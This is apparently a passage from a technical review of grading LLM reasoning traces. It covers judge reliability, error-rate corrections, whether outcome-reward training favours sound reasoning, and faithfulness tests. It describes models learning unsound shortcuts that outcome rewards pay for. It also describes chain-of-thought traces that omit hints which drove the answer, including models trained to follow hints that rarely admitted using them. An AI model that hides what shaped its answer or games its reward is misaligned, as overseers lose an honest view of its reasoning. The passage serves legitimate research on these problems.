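Weak graders fail by accepting almost every step. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones. This weakness did not show on easier tests. The same model scored 58.0 for finding the first error on ProcessBench, but 2.5 on this harder test. The step reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3.

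Even the best grader, GPT-5, often rejected a solution without finding where it first went wrong. When asked to label every step, it rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but its scores imply it located the first error correctly in only 107 of them. GPT-5 was still better at finding the first error this way than when asked for it directly. Labelling every step also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on finding the first error from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered the score of a weaker model, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, from 45.2 to 33.6.

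The location of the error matters because a judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) argues that a method that produces correct verdicts may not carry over to new problems if the judge never finds the real flaw. To test this, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues built five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains long solutions that experts either confirmed or annotated with specific errors. On some tasks, the experts did better than the best models tested.

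FindTheFlaws focuses on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong. A judge can often tell that a solution with such an error is wrong by solving the problem and comparing answers. If a trace reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning, the answers match, so the judge has to find the error in the steps.

### Why judges miss errors

One cause is the grader's limited ability to solve the problem itself. Pandit and colleagues found that graders ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve hard mathematics problems. In one case they examined where Seed-OSS-36B disagreed with the annotators, Gemini 2.5 Pro had made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

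Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, examined what a small judge, Qwen3-8B, writes when it makes mistakes. In one trace, a step simplified (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44 instead of *x* + 59. The judge repeated the story about bandages behind the calculation and approved the result without recalculating it. In another case, it rejected a correct area of 4 × 5 = 20 square yards because the solution was unclear about which side was the length.

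The researchers suspected that the judge already leaned toward approving or rejecting a step before it wrote its comments. To test this, they compared the model's internal activity at the paragraph break before correct rejections with its activity at the break before mistaken approvals. Adding the difference to the activity at later breaks made the judge stricter, and a similar adjustment made it more lenient. Applying the stricter setting everywhere caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions, so strictness alone cannot make up for a judge's inability to do the mathematics.

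Letting a judge reason longer helps. When gpt-oss-120B reasoned at length before grading, its balanced F1 on Hard2Verify's steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful gain. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is sequential, so several quick readings can't replace a careful one. They also found that models were usually better at grading their own steps than at writing correct ones. This is a modest result, because a grader that accepted every step would be right exactly as often as the model's steps were correct.

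Fluent writing can also mislead judges. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had language models judge whether answers to factual questions were right, with and without the trace that led to them. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and 23.2% were right. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, it accepted about half of the wrong ones without the trace and 86% with it.

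Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, became stricter when it saw the trace. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 29% to 8%, but the share of right answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%. These rejections are mistakes in a test of answers, but some might be correct in a test of soundness, since a right answer can follow flawed steps. Better traces could mislead strong judges too, because every judge accepted more answers after seeing traces by DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model than Qwen3-8B.

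To separate style from content, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the traces, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% with the sentences at the start and to 39.2% with them at the end. With four false sentences, the rates were 23.4% and 36.2%. So interrupting the trace affected this judge more than whether the added sentences were true. These experiments are indirect evidence about grading steps, because the judges graded only answers and had to give a verdict without reasoning first.

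In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that knowing the correct answer helps a judge find faulty steps. They tested four recent small models on PRMBench, a collection of solutions with deliberately planted errors. The models looked for redundant steps, invalid steps and subtler faults such as missing conditions, both with and without the answer. Of the 12 comparisons, 11 showed no significant difference. The exception was a tiny improvement for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on redundant steps when it had the answer.

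Showing the judge the correct answer changed its accuracy on invalid steps by at most one percentage point. Ling and colleagues conclude that reasoning flaws do not come from uncertainty about the answer. It is safer to conclude only that knowing the answer helps little in checking the steps. The averages could also hide harm on traces that reach the correct answer through flawed steps, because the matching answer might lead a judge to accept those steps. Pathak and colleagues showed their judge the correct answer, so their scores may be affected in this way.

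### Correcting a judge's count

An imperfect judge can still be useful for estimating how many traces are flawed, provided that its error rates are known. Suppose it grades 1,000 correctly answered traces, of which 200 are flawed. It flags 70% of the flawed traces and 10% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Sound | 80 | 720 | 800 |
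| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The judge flagged 22% of the traces as flawed. This is close to the true 20%, but only because its 80 false alarms roughly offset the 60 flawed traces it missed. Of the 220 traces it flagged, 80 (36%) were sound.

In general, if the true share of flawed traces is *θ*, and the judge flags a share *s* of flawed traces and *f* of sound ones, the share it reports is

*r* = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

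Solving for *θ* gives the correction:

*θ* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Here, (0.22 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.20, which is the true rate.

Without the correction, the same judge would greatly overstate the share of flawed traces in a better model. If only 50 of the 1,000 traces were flawed, it would flag 35 of them and 95 of the 950 sound ones. It would report a rate of 13% instead of 5%, and 73% of its flags would be wrong. The formula again gives the true rate, (0.13 − 0.10) ÷ 0.60 = 0.05. The uncorrected rates also understate the gap between the two models, at 9 percentage points instead of 15. If half of the traces were flawed, the judge would understate the rate, reporting 40%.

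The correction is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and has long been used in epidemiology. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied when it fails for language models that grade answers. The correction's denominator, *s* − *f*, which is 0.60 in the example, is the quantity *J* that measures how much random checker errors weaken training. As *J* approaches zero, the judge treats flawed and sound traces almost alike, and small errors in the estimated rates become large errors in the result. On Hard2Verify's steps, GPT-5 has a *J* of about 0.73 and GPT-4.1 only 0.12, so a correction based on GPT-4.1 would multiply such errors by about eight.

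Even a fairly good judge can give misleading results if its error rates differ between models' traces. Suppose the judge in the example wrongly flags 13% of the better model's sound traces, perhaps because they are written in an unusual style. It would then flag about 16% of all that model's traces. A correction that still assumed it wrongly flags 10% of sound traces would estimate that nearly 10% of the model's traces are unsound, twice the true rate.

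Fiedler found a real case of this with two judges of answers to biology questions. One, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, one comparison confidently favoured the less accurate model. Hard2Verify suggests the same risk in grading steps, since every judge Pandit and colleagues compared caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors more easily than the stronger models' errors.

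The remedy is to have people label some traces from each model. A method called PPI++ then starts from the human count and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose people find that 18 of 100 labelled traces are flawed, while the judge flags 21 of the same 100 and 22% of the unlabelled ones. If the judge's adjustment gets full weight, the estimate is 18% + (22% − 21%), or 19%. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ performed better than Rogan–Gladen when the judge was weak. Both methods can correct a published rate, but they don't identify which traces are flawed, so they can't be used to remove flawed traces from a training set.

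### Scores that look beyond one trace

A model can write very different traces for the same question, so a grade for one trace may not represent the others. CoT-Pass@K, for example, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of *K* attempts has both a right answer and a correct trace. The Filtered Reasoning Score of Pathak and colleagues is based on the traces in which the model is most confident, since many systems use confidence to choose what to show.

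To compute it, the researchers sample 16 traces per problem. They measure confidence by taking the 10% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities and averaging those probabilities. From the most confident tenth of all traces on a benchmark, they draw 50 for the judge to score from 1 to 5 on the four qualities. A trace with scores *s₁* to *s₄* gets

[(*s₁* − 1) + (*s₂* − 1) + (*s₃* − 1) + (*s₄* − 1)] ÷ 16

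and the Filtered Reasoning Score is the average over the 50 traces, given here on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3 would give a trace 75.

Pathak and colleagues tested nine fairly small open models on six benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest accuracy, 73.5%, but came seventh on the new score, with 68.1. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was only 42.9% accurate but came second, with 79.9. On one set of mathematics problems, two models with the same accuracy (63.6%) got 94.0 and 77.5 on the new score.

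Some of these differences don't reflect soundness. Phi-4-Reasoning scored only 69.7, although 79.3% of its most confident traces had right answers. Many of those traces contained a short correct solution followed by endless repetition, which lowered the scores for consistency and usefulness while raising the model's measured confidence. The benchmarks also include questions that hardly need steps. In a CommonsenseQA example given by Nwadike and colleagues, someone wants to go where the people are, and the answer is "populated areas". Word association is enough to answer this, so grades for a trace on such a question are weak evidence about reasoning.

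Another approach is to challenge the model and see whether it keeps its answer. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (Abbasloo, 2025) introduced a Microsoft method for this called SIEV. A model first answers a question and gives its reasoning. A second copy of the model then argues for a different answer, having been told to object even if the original is right. Finally, the first copy reads the objection and updates its answer. On the pens problem, the objection might be that the shop bought 6 pens, and a model that gave in would change its answer from 30 to 42.

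Abbasloo applied SIEV to 21 models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, o3's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 93.6% after the challenge, and GPT-5-chat's from 96.4% to 56.2%. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, o3's fell from 92.2% to 90.3% and GPT-5-chat's from 88.2% to 50.5%. No model improved on average on either benchmark.

Some models had an easier test because their objections were weak. GPT-5-nano still had 84.4% of its GSM8K answers right after the challenge, but its second copy had proposed a different answer only 15.5% of the time. SIEV therefore also reports a combined score,

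*D* = *p* × (0.7 + 0.3*q*)

where *p* is the accuracy after the challenge and *q* is the share of objections with a different answer. GPT-5-nano gets 63.0, compared with 92.3 for o3.

Abbasloo interprets the drops as a sign of fragile reasoning. They could also come from deference, since a model can write a sound trace and then give in to a confident objection. SIEV scores only the final answers and includes no human grades of the traces, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. The results also depend on which model writes the objections. GPT-5's accuracy after the challenge was 5.4 to 14 percentage points higher when another model wrote them.

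## Whether rewarding correct answers also makes reasoning sounder

An outcome reward ignores the steps of a trace, but it can still favour sound traces if they reach the right answer more often than unsound ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) formalised this idea as a theorem about GRPO, which scores each reply against other replies to the same question.

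### The case that it does

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's traces on a question are sound. Sound traces end in the right answer with probability α, and unsound ones with probability β. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean reward in a large group of replies is

μ = *p*α + (1 − *p*)β

and the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). A sound trace earns α on average, so its expected GRPO advantage is

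(α − μ) ÷ σ = (1 − *p*)(α − β) ÷ σ

An unsound trace earns β on average, so its expected advantage is

(β − μ) ÷ σ = −*p*(α − β) ÷ σ

If α is greater than β and the model writes both kinds of trace, the first number is positive and the second is negative. Training then makes sound traces more likely, even though no one checks the individual steps.

The assumption that α is greater than β is plausible. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, α was 1 and β about 0.22. On a question with that study's mix of sound and unsound traces, a sound trace would have an expected advantage of 0.73 and an unsound one −0.89. If we treat the answer as an imperfect test of the steps, the gap α − β equals *J*, which measures how much checker errors weaken training.

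Wen and colleagues expect the gap to widen during training, as the model reasons better and relies less on false associations. To check for this, they repeated DAPO, an openly published training recipe, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B model and had another model judge the traces. From the first steps of training, the judge found no error in a growing share of the traces that led to right answers.

They also trained fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B on traces from different stages of this process. Later traces produced more accurate copies, and traces from the finished model produced a copy about as accurate as the finished model itself. But later traces were also better training material than earlier ones among those in which the judge had found errors. So this test measures how well training on the traces helps a model reach right answers, which is not quite the same as measuring whether their reasoning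 is sound.

More direct support comes from *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), which used OpenAI's o4-mini to look for specific mistakes made by models with 7 billion parameters. RLVR reduced errors in deriving probabilities, copying numbers and doing arithmetic, generally by more than training on worked reasoning did.

The theorem has two limits. It covers only the questions used in training, and Wen and colleagues say it guarantees nothing about new ones. It also concerns the share of all traces that are sound. That share can grow while the trace error rate, which is measured only on traces with right answers, stays the same or rises.

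### New ability or better odds

Wen and colleagues were responding to a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. It began with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, who compared trained models with the base models they came from. Their measure was *Pass@K*, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts at a problem has the right answer. If a model writes *G* replies and *c* of them are right, the estimate is

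Pass@K = 1 − (*G* − *c* choose *K*) ÷ (*G* choose *K*)

where "*n* choose *K*" is the number of ways to pick *K* replies out of *n*. Three of the eight replies to the pens problem in the earlier table end in 30, so Pass@4 is 1 − 5/70, or about 93%.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, for example, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' traces. In their view, RLVR makes successful traces more likely but reduces the range of problems that the model can solve at all.

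Many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program picking numbers at random would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read some traces themselves. On the hardest usable GSM8K questions, the base model and the trained model each got 25 right at least once. The base model had at least one correct trace for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. On hard AIME questions, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, excluding one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These numbers are too small to show which model reasons better, but they show that the base model was not only guessing.

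Wen and colleagues proposed *CoT-Pass@K*, the stricter measure that also requires a correct trace. It replaces *c* in the formula with *d*, the number of right answers with correct traces. In the pens example, *d* is 2 because one of the three right replies contains the error "3 × 12 = 38", so CoT-Pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model again caught up on ordinary Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. One of the base model's lucky answers was 480, the correct answer to a question about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model reached it after assuming that the rhombus was a square and then putting the crossing point on the curve instead of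 at the origin.

The result depends on the judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model that checked each trace three times. Wen and colleagues reported results for traces that passed at least one check, most checks or all three, and read some of the disputed cases themselves. Repeating the check helps only to the extent that the judge's mistakes vary between checks.

The judge's errors could make the base model look better or worse than it is. If the base model wrote 50 flawed traces with right answers and the judge wrongly passed 5% of such traces, there would be a 92% chance that at least one got through, giving the base model credit it didn't deserve. The judge could also wrongly reject the base model's sound traces, because its instructions count missing steps as errors and a short but valid solution might fail.

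The gap also depended on the test. It was smaller on two easier sets of mathematics problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces showed no clear gain at large *K* from further RLVR in mathematics, even on the stricter measure. They did gain on competitive programming, where passing all the tests by luck is much harder. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Wen and colleagues attributed the whole paradox to flaws in Pass@K. The published version adds that the training recipe and benchmark also matter.

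Later work has not settled the dispute. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists evidence for both sides: a finding that reinforcement learning changes only 1–4% of tokens, always to one of the base model's five most likely choices, and gains on problems that the base model could not solve. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes what a model writes without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond its base.

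*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these views. The chance of completing an argument without an error falls exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete 20 steps correctly in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step, it will do so in about 36%. Small improvements to a model's existing skills can therefore enable it to complete valid arguments that it almost never completed before.

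Whether RLVR only reweights traces the model could already write matters less for soundness. A model that could already write both "3 × 12 = 36" and "3 × 12 = 38" becomes sounder if training makes it write the first more often, and this may require changing just one token. If RLVR does only reweight existing traces, we still need to know whether the sound ones gain the most probability.

### When a shortcut pays better

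The theorem gives only the average advantage of all unsound traces, so some kinds can do much better than others. Take the pupils' false rule for subtracting negative numbers, which is a reliable shortcut on (−8) − (−5). Suppose that a model writes three kinds of trace on a question, one of them a shortcut like this:

| Kind of trace | Share of traces | Ends in the right answer | Expected advantage |
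|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 90% | +0.96 |
| Ordinary unsound | 60% | 10% | −0.66 |
| Shortcut | 10% | 95% | +1.06 |

The mean reward is 0.27 + 0.06 + 0.095 = 0.425, and the standard deviation is about 0.494. The shortcut's expected advantage is (0.95 − 0.425) ÷ 0.494, or about 1.06. The share of all unsound traces that are right, β, is about 0.22 (0.155 ÷ 0.7), far below α at 0.9. The theorem's condition therefore holds, and unsound traces have a negative advantage on average (−0.41). But the shortcut has the highest advantage of the three kinds of trace, and about 36% of the right answers come from unsound traces.

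What happens next depends on how training changes the mix. As a simple model, let the share of each kind grow at a rate equal to its share times its advantage, and keep the success rates fixed:

| Point in training | Sound | Ordinary unsound | Shortcut | Accuracy | Unsound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 60% | 10% | 42.5% | 36% |
| Lowest unsound share | 62% | 14% | 24% | 80% | 30% |
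| Most sound traces | 68% | 2% | 30% | 90% | 32% |
| Shortcut catches up | 50% | 0% | 50% | 92.5% | 51% |

At first, training mostly removes the ordinary unsound traces, and reasoning becomes sounder. But a growing share of the unsound traces that remain reach correct answers, so β rises. Once β passes 0.9, the theorem's condition fails and the share of sound traces starts to fall. Accuracy keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only accuracy would not notice the decline.

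A real model can avoid this outcome in two ways. First, its sound traces may become more reliable, and training would favor them over the shortcut if they were right more than 95% of the time. Second, training changes weights that the model uses for every question. The false subtraction rule gives the wrong answer to (−5) − (−8), so training on both questions would discourage it. Shortcuts that work across most of the training set are more dangerous because training is less likely to discourage them.

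Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studied the end point of such training mathematically. If two traces are both certain to reach the right answer, an outcome reward scores them equally, even if only one is sound. Xu compares a model at this end point to a "clever slacker" that earns the full reward but leaves out whatever the reward doesn't measure. Such a model can be optimal for the reward used in training and still fall short on a fuller reward that also measures the quality of the steps.

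Xu also proved that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can break a tie between choices. To do this, Xu adds a small amount to the long-run value of one of the tied choices, then works backwards to find a reward that would produce those values. The new reward differs from the old one by less than twice that amount, yet the best policy now makes a different choice, which is the "cliff" in the paper's title.

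The three-way example behaves similarly. If the shortcut were right 89% of the time instead of 95%, sound traces would eventually dominate. A small length penalty, which developers use to discourage rambling, could also determine which kind of trace dominates, by favouring the shorter kind. Xu shows that rewarding a model for keeping its choices varied makes its behaviour change smoothly, but also makes it more random. The analysis concerns a model that has fully optimised its reward. Real training stops well before that, so the analysis shows how sound reasoning could be lost, not how often this happens.

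### Answers that a model can guess

Questions with few possible answers make the problem worse, because an unsound trace will often reach the right answer by chance. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice question about magnets. The picture shows two south poles facing each other, which repel. The model mistook one for a north pole and concluded that the magnets attract, but it still picked the right option.

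Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, studied questions that are too hard for a model. They call a question solvable if the model's true success rate on it is higher than random guessing would give. They estimate the probability that a question is solvable from the number of correct answers in a sample of the model's responses, assuming at first that every success rate is equally likely.

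With five options and 32 replies, guessing gives about six right answers. The table shows how much credit each right answer gets. The third column leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as a variant called DrGRPO does. The last column multiplies the third by the probability that the question is solvable.

| Right answers out of 32 | GRPO advantage | DrGRPO advantage | Probability that the question is solvable | Adjusted advantage |
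|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.57 | 0.97 | 0.6% | 0.01 |
| 6 | 2.08 | 0.81 | 50% | 0.41 |
| 12 | 1.29 | 0.63 | 99% | 0.62 |
| 24 | 0.58 | 0.25 | nearly 100% | 0.25 |

GRPO gives a right answer the most credit when it is the only right one in its group, which is also when it is most likely to be a lucky guess. The theorem does not rule out reinforcing such guesses. If the model has no sound traces for a question, *p* is zero, and so is the average advantage of its unsound traces. Training still makes the lucky guesses more likely and the unlucky ones less likely, so it can reinforce anything the lucky ones happen to share.

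These lucky traces are also poor training data. Schumann and Riezler trained copies of a model on sets of 2,000 traces that reached the right answer, grouped by how many of the 32 replies to the question had been right. Traces from questions that the model almost never or nearly always got right brought little improvement. Traces from questions between these extremes helped most.

They then trained Llama3 1B, a small model from Meta, by reinforcement learning on AQuA, a set of five-choice mathematics questions. A judge checked the traces behind right answers on this and two other tests. The last two columns below combine the first two, so they are approximate:

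| Test | Training | Right answers | Right answers with a sound trace | Sound and right, of all traces | Flawed but right, of all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Before | 41.9% | 47.0% | 20% | 22% |
| AQuA | After | 58.9% | 63.7% | 38% | 21% |
| MATH | Before | 45.1% | 45.7% | 21% | 24% |
| MATH | After | 62.5% | 46.3% | 29% | 34% |
| GSM8K | Before | 55.6% | 66.0% | 37% | 19% |
| GSM8K | After | 77.4% | 71.2% | 55% | 22% |

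Sound traces with right answers became more common on all three tests, as we would expect from the theorem. On AQuA, traces that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning did not become more common. On MATH, both kinds did, so accuracy rose by 17 percentage points while the trace error rate stayed at about 54%. Soundness improved most on the kind of question used in training.

The adjusted advantage, which gives less credit for likely guesses, raised the share of right answers with sound traces a little further, to 65.0% on AQuA, 50.0% on MATH and 73.5% on GSM8K. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Half of the right answers on MATH still had flawed traces.

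Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found a similar problem in mathematics questions without answer options. They looked at questions that small models initially got right less than 10% of the time. One model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, improved steadily on 26% of these questions during training. On another 30%, its accuracy stayed below 10%, even though it sometimes answered correctly and earned the reward. Many of its correct answers to this second group came from incoherent or mistaken steps.

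Chen and colleagues tried giving each question the same number of right and wrong replies, loosening the limits on how far each update can move the model, and training the model directly on correct solutions. None of these closed the gap. They also calculated how each question would change the model's weights. The questions on which the model failed to improve would change the weights in different directions from the other questions and from one another, so what the model learned elsewhere did not carry over to them.

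This is an important qualification to the theorem, because a positive advantage on a right answer did not improve the model's reasoning on these questions. For the most part, it did not teach the model a reliable shortcut either. But with longer training, success on some of these questions rose sharply while performance on unseen problems fell, which would fit a model that had learned the answers but not how to work them out.

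### How many right answers still have flawed traces

Soundness can also decline during training. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tracked a model that answers questions about images as it was trained with an outcome reward. The model's accuracy rose from 51% to 54%. A separate score for the reliability of its reasoning peaked at about 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps, then fell to 47.4% by step 140. This resembles the three-way example, where soundness improves at first and then declines while accuracy keeps rising.

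One of the highest measured rates of right answers with flawed reasoning comes from question answering with retrieval, in which a model searches a collection of documents before it answers. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, tested five systems on 1,500 questions that each require several facts. They counted how often a right answer followed at least one flawed step, excluding the answer step. This happened in 40.3% of 447 right answers from a system trained only on whether its final answers were right, and in 26.8% of 474 from PRO-Step, their own system, which also takes the quality of each step into account.

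The two systems learned from the same sets of sampled traces with the same settings, so they differed only in how Kim and colleagues chose which steps to prefer. When they chose by final answer alone, flawed but successful traces were on the preferred side 19.8% of the time, compared with 10.7% when they also used a step reward model. Both systems learned from a fixed set of paired examples, one better and one worse, rather than through online RLVR, in which a model keeps writing new replies and learning from them. Search-R1, which did use online reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, had a rate of 33.3%.

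The absolute figures are uncertain because of the grader. This was QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, which was not told which system had written each trace. It agreed with the research team on 84% of steps in 50 traces. On a larger sample, its agreement with Claude Opus 4.7 had a κ of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. κ varied widely by type of step, from 0.82 for answer steps to 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. The error count leaves out answer steps, where agreement was best.

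The grading rules also penalized more than unsound reasoning. A step could fail because it repeated the question or because a search found nothing useful, even if the model recovered later. The grader, QwQ-32B, had also supplied the labels for PRO-Step's step reward model, so part of PRO-Step's advantage may come from learning to match this grader's judgments. Kim and colleagues give no rate for the model before training, so the 40.3% shows that many traces were still flawed after training on answers, but not that this training made flawed traces more common.

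*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) adds that accuracy can improve even when the trace contributes little to the answer.

Wen and colleagues also found that flawed reasoning remained in their own training run. After 400 steps, Qwen2.5-32B answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time. Yet on the median question of this kind, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. The judge may have been wrong to reject some of these traces, but an outcome reward cannot correct the real errors in the others, because training on a question stops once every reply gives the correct answer.

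## Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

Grading the steps of a trace cannot show whether they produced the answer. A model that copies "30" from the margin of the pens problem and then writes out the correct calculation will pass every check of its steps.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which information from the question can reach the answer, one through the trace and one direct. A model can use both at once, because the question is still part of its input when it writes the answer. To find out how much the trace contributes, researchers cut it short, insert errors into it, plant a hint in the question, or give the trace to a second model without the question.

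### Cutting the trace short

A model that depends on its trace should do worse if it has to answer before finishing it. Suppose a researcher stops the pens trace after "3 × 12 =" and makes the model answer. If the answer is still 30, the model did not need the rest of the trace to reach it. Lanham and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. According to the summary in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), cutting the trace short often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models.

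The result also depends on the task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes cutting traces at steps where the model seemed to have already settled on an answer. On some tasks the removed text was padding, but on others the model was still using it to compute the answer.

Researchers can also let the model write a new ending instead of forcing an answer. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, typically sampled 128 endings from each of many points in a trace and recorded how often they reached the correct answer. In 20% of the successful traces that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote for the 2024 AIME, this rate stayed near zero until it jumped at the very end. The researchers read these traces and found that the model was usually guessing, with no support from its earlier steps. Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, produced no traces of this kind.

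The same study gives evidence that the content of a trace can matter a great deal. A weaker model given as little as the first 20% of a stronger model's trace began to solve problems it had not solved before.

A step can be necessary without changing the success rate. If a model always works out 3 × 12 correctly, new endings that start just before "3 × 12 = 36" will be right as often as those that start just after it, even if the model needs to write that line every time.

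### Inserting errors

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of the trace, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. After a change from 36 to 38 in the pens problem, a model could follow the error to 32, openly correct it, or go on to 30 without comment. The table shows what Google's Gemma-2-9B did on three sets of questions:

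| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Ignored the error | Openly corrected it | Reached a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-level word problems (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The inserted error led to wrong answers more often on questions that the model found harder. The three sets are not quite comparable, because the word problems had wrong numbers inserted and the other two sets had false claims in words. Jia and Mu therefore swapped the error types. False claims led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on the word problems, while wrong numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on the hard set's arithmetic questions. So task difficulty mattered much more than the type of error.

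The split between ignored and corrected errors is far less certain. When Jia and Mu varied the judge's instructions, the share of recoveries classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

A recovery also doesn't prove that the trace had no effect on the answer. A model that detects the error in "3 × 12 = 38" and recalculates is using its written work. Jia and Mu say that they measure how tightly the text constrains what comes next, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

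*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) identifies another weakness in these tests. A model may react to an answer stated in the trace rather than to the reasoning around it. If a researcher changes the end of the pens trace to "36 − 6 = 32" and the model answers 32, it may have copied the last number. The test would then make the calculation look important even if the model had not used it.

### Planting a hint

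A researcher can also add a hint to the question that is likely to influence the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. Anthropic did this in April 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using multiple-choice questions. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For a more troubling type of hint, a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude's trace mentioned it 41% of the time and R1's 19%. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so a preference for short explanations was not the cause of the omissions.

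Anthropic used outcome rewards to train an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its traces and so mention hints more often. It did at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

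Those models are now old, and Anthropic reported that the test no longer worked on some newer ones because they had largely stopped using the hints. Redwood Research repeated the test on thirty models and found that all of them still followed some wrong hints, although newer Claude models did so less than older ones.

All thirty were also more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a right one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap was an artefact, because the researchers gave right hints only on questions that a model had previously got wrong, and it sometimes solved such a question by itself on a second try. Excluding these questions reduced the gap to 19 points.

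Redwood could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for R1. In Redwood's tests, R1 followed wrong hints far less often, and its traces looked much more faithful when Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. When the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same traces, the result was close to Anthropic's 39%, so that figure depends heavily on the judge. For the newest models, Redwood could read only summaries of the traces, which may leave out hints that the full traces mention.

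Anthropic acknowledged that its questions may have been too easy to require a trace, and that a model might find it harder to hide its reasoning on tasks that do require one. METR, which evaluates AI models, makes a related argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, suggesting that the trace be treated as a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning. A reader can learn a lot from a scratchpad even if it doesn't record everything that influenced the answer.

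### Measuring importance and sufficiency

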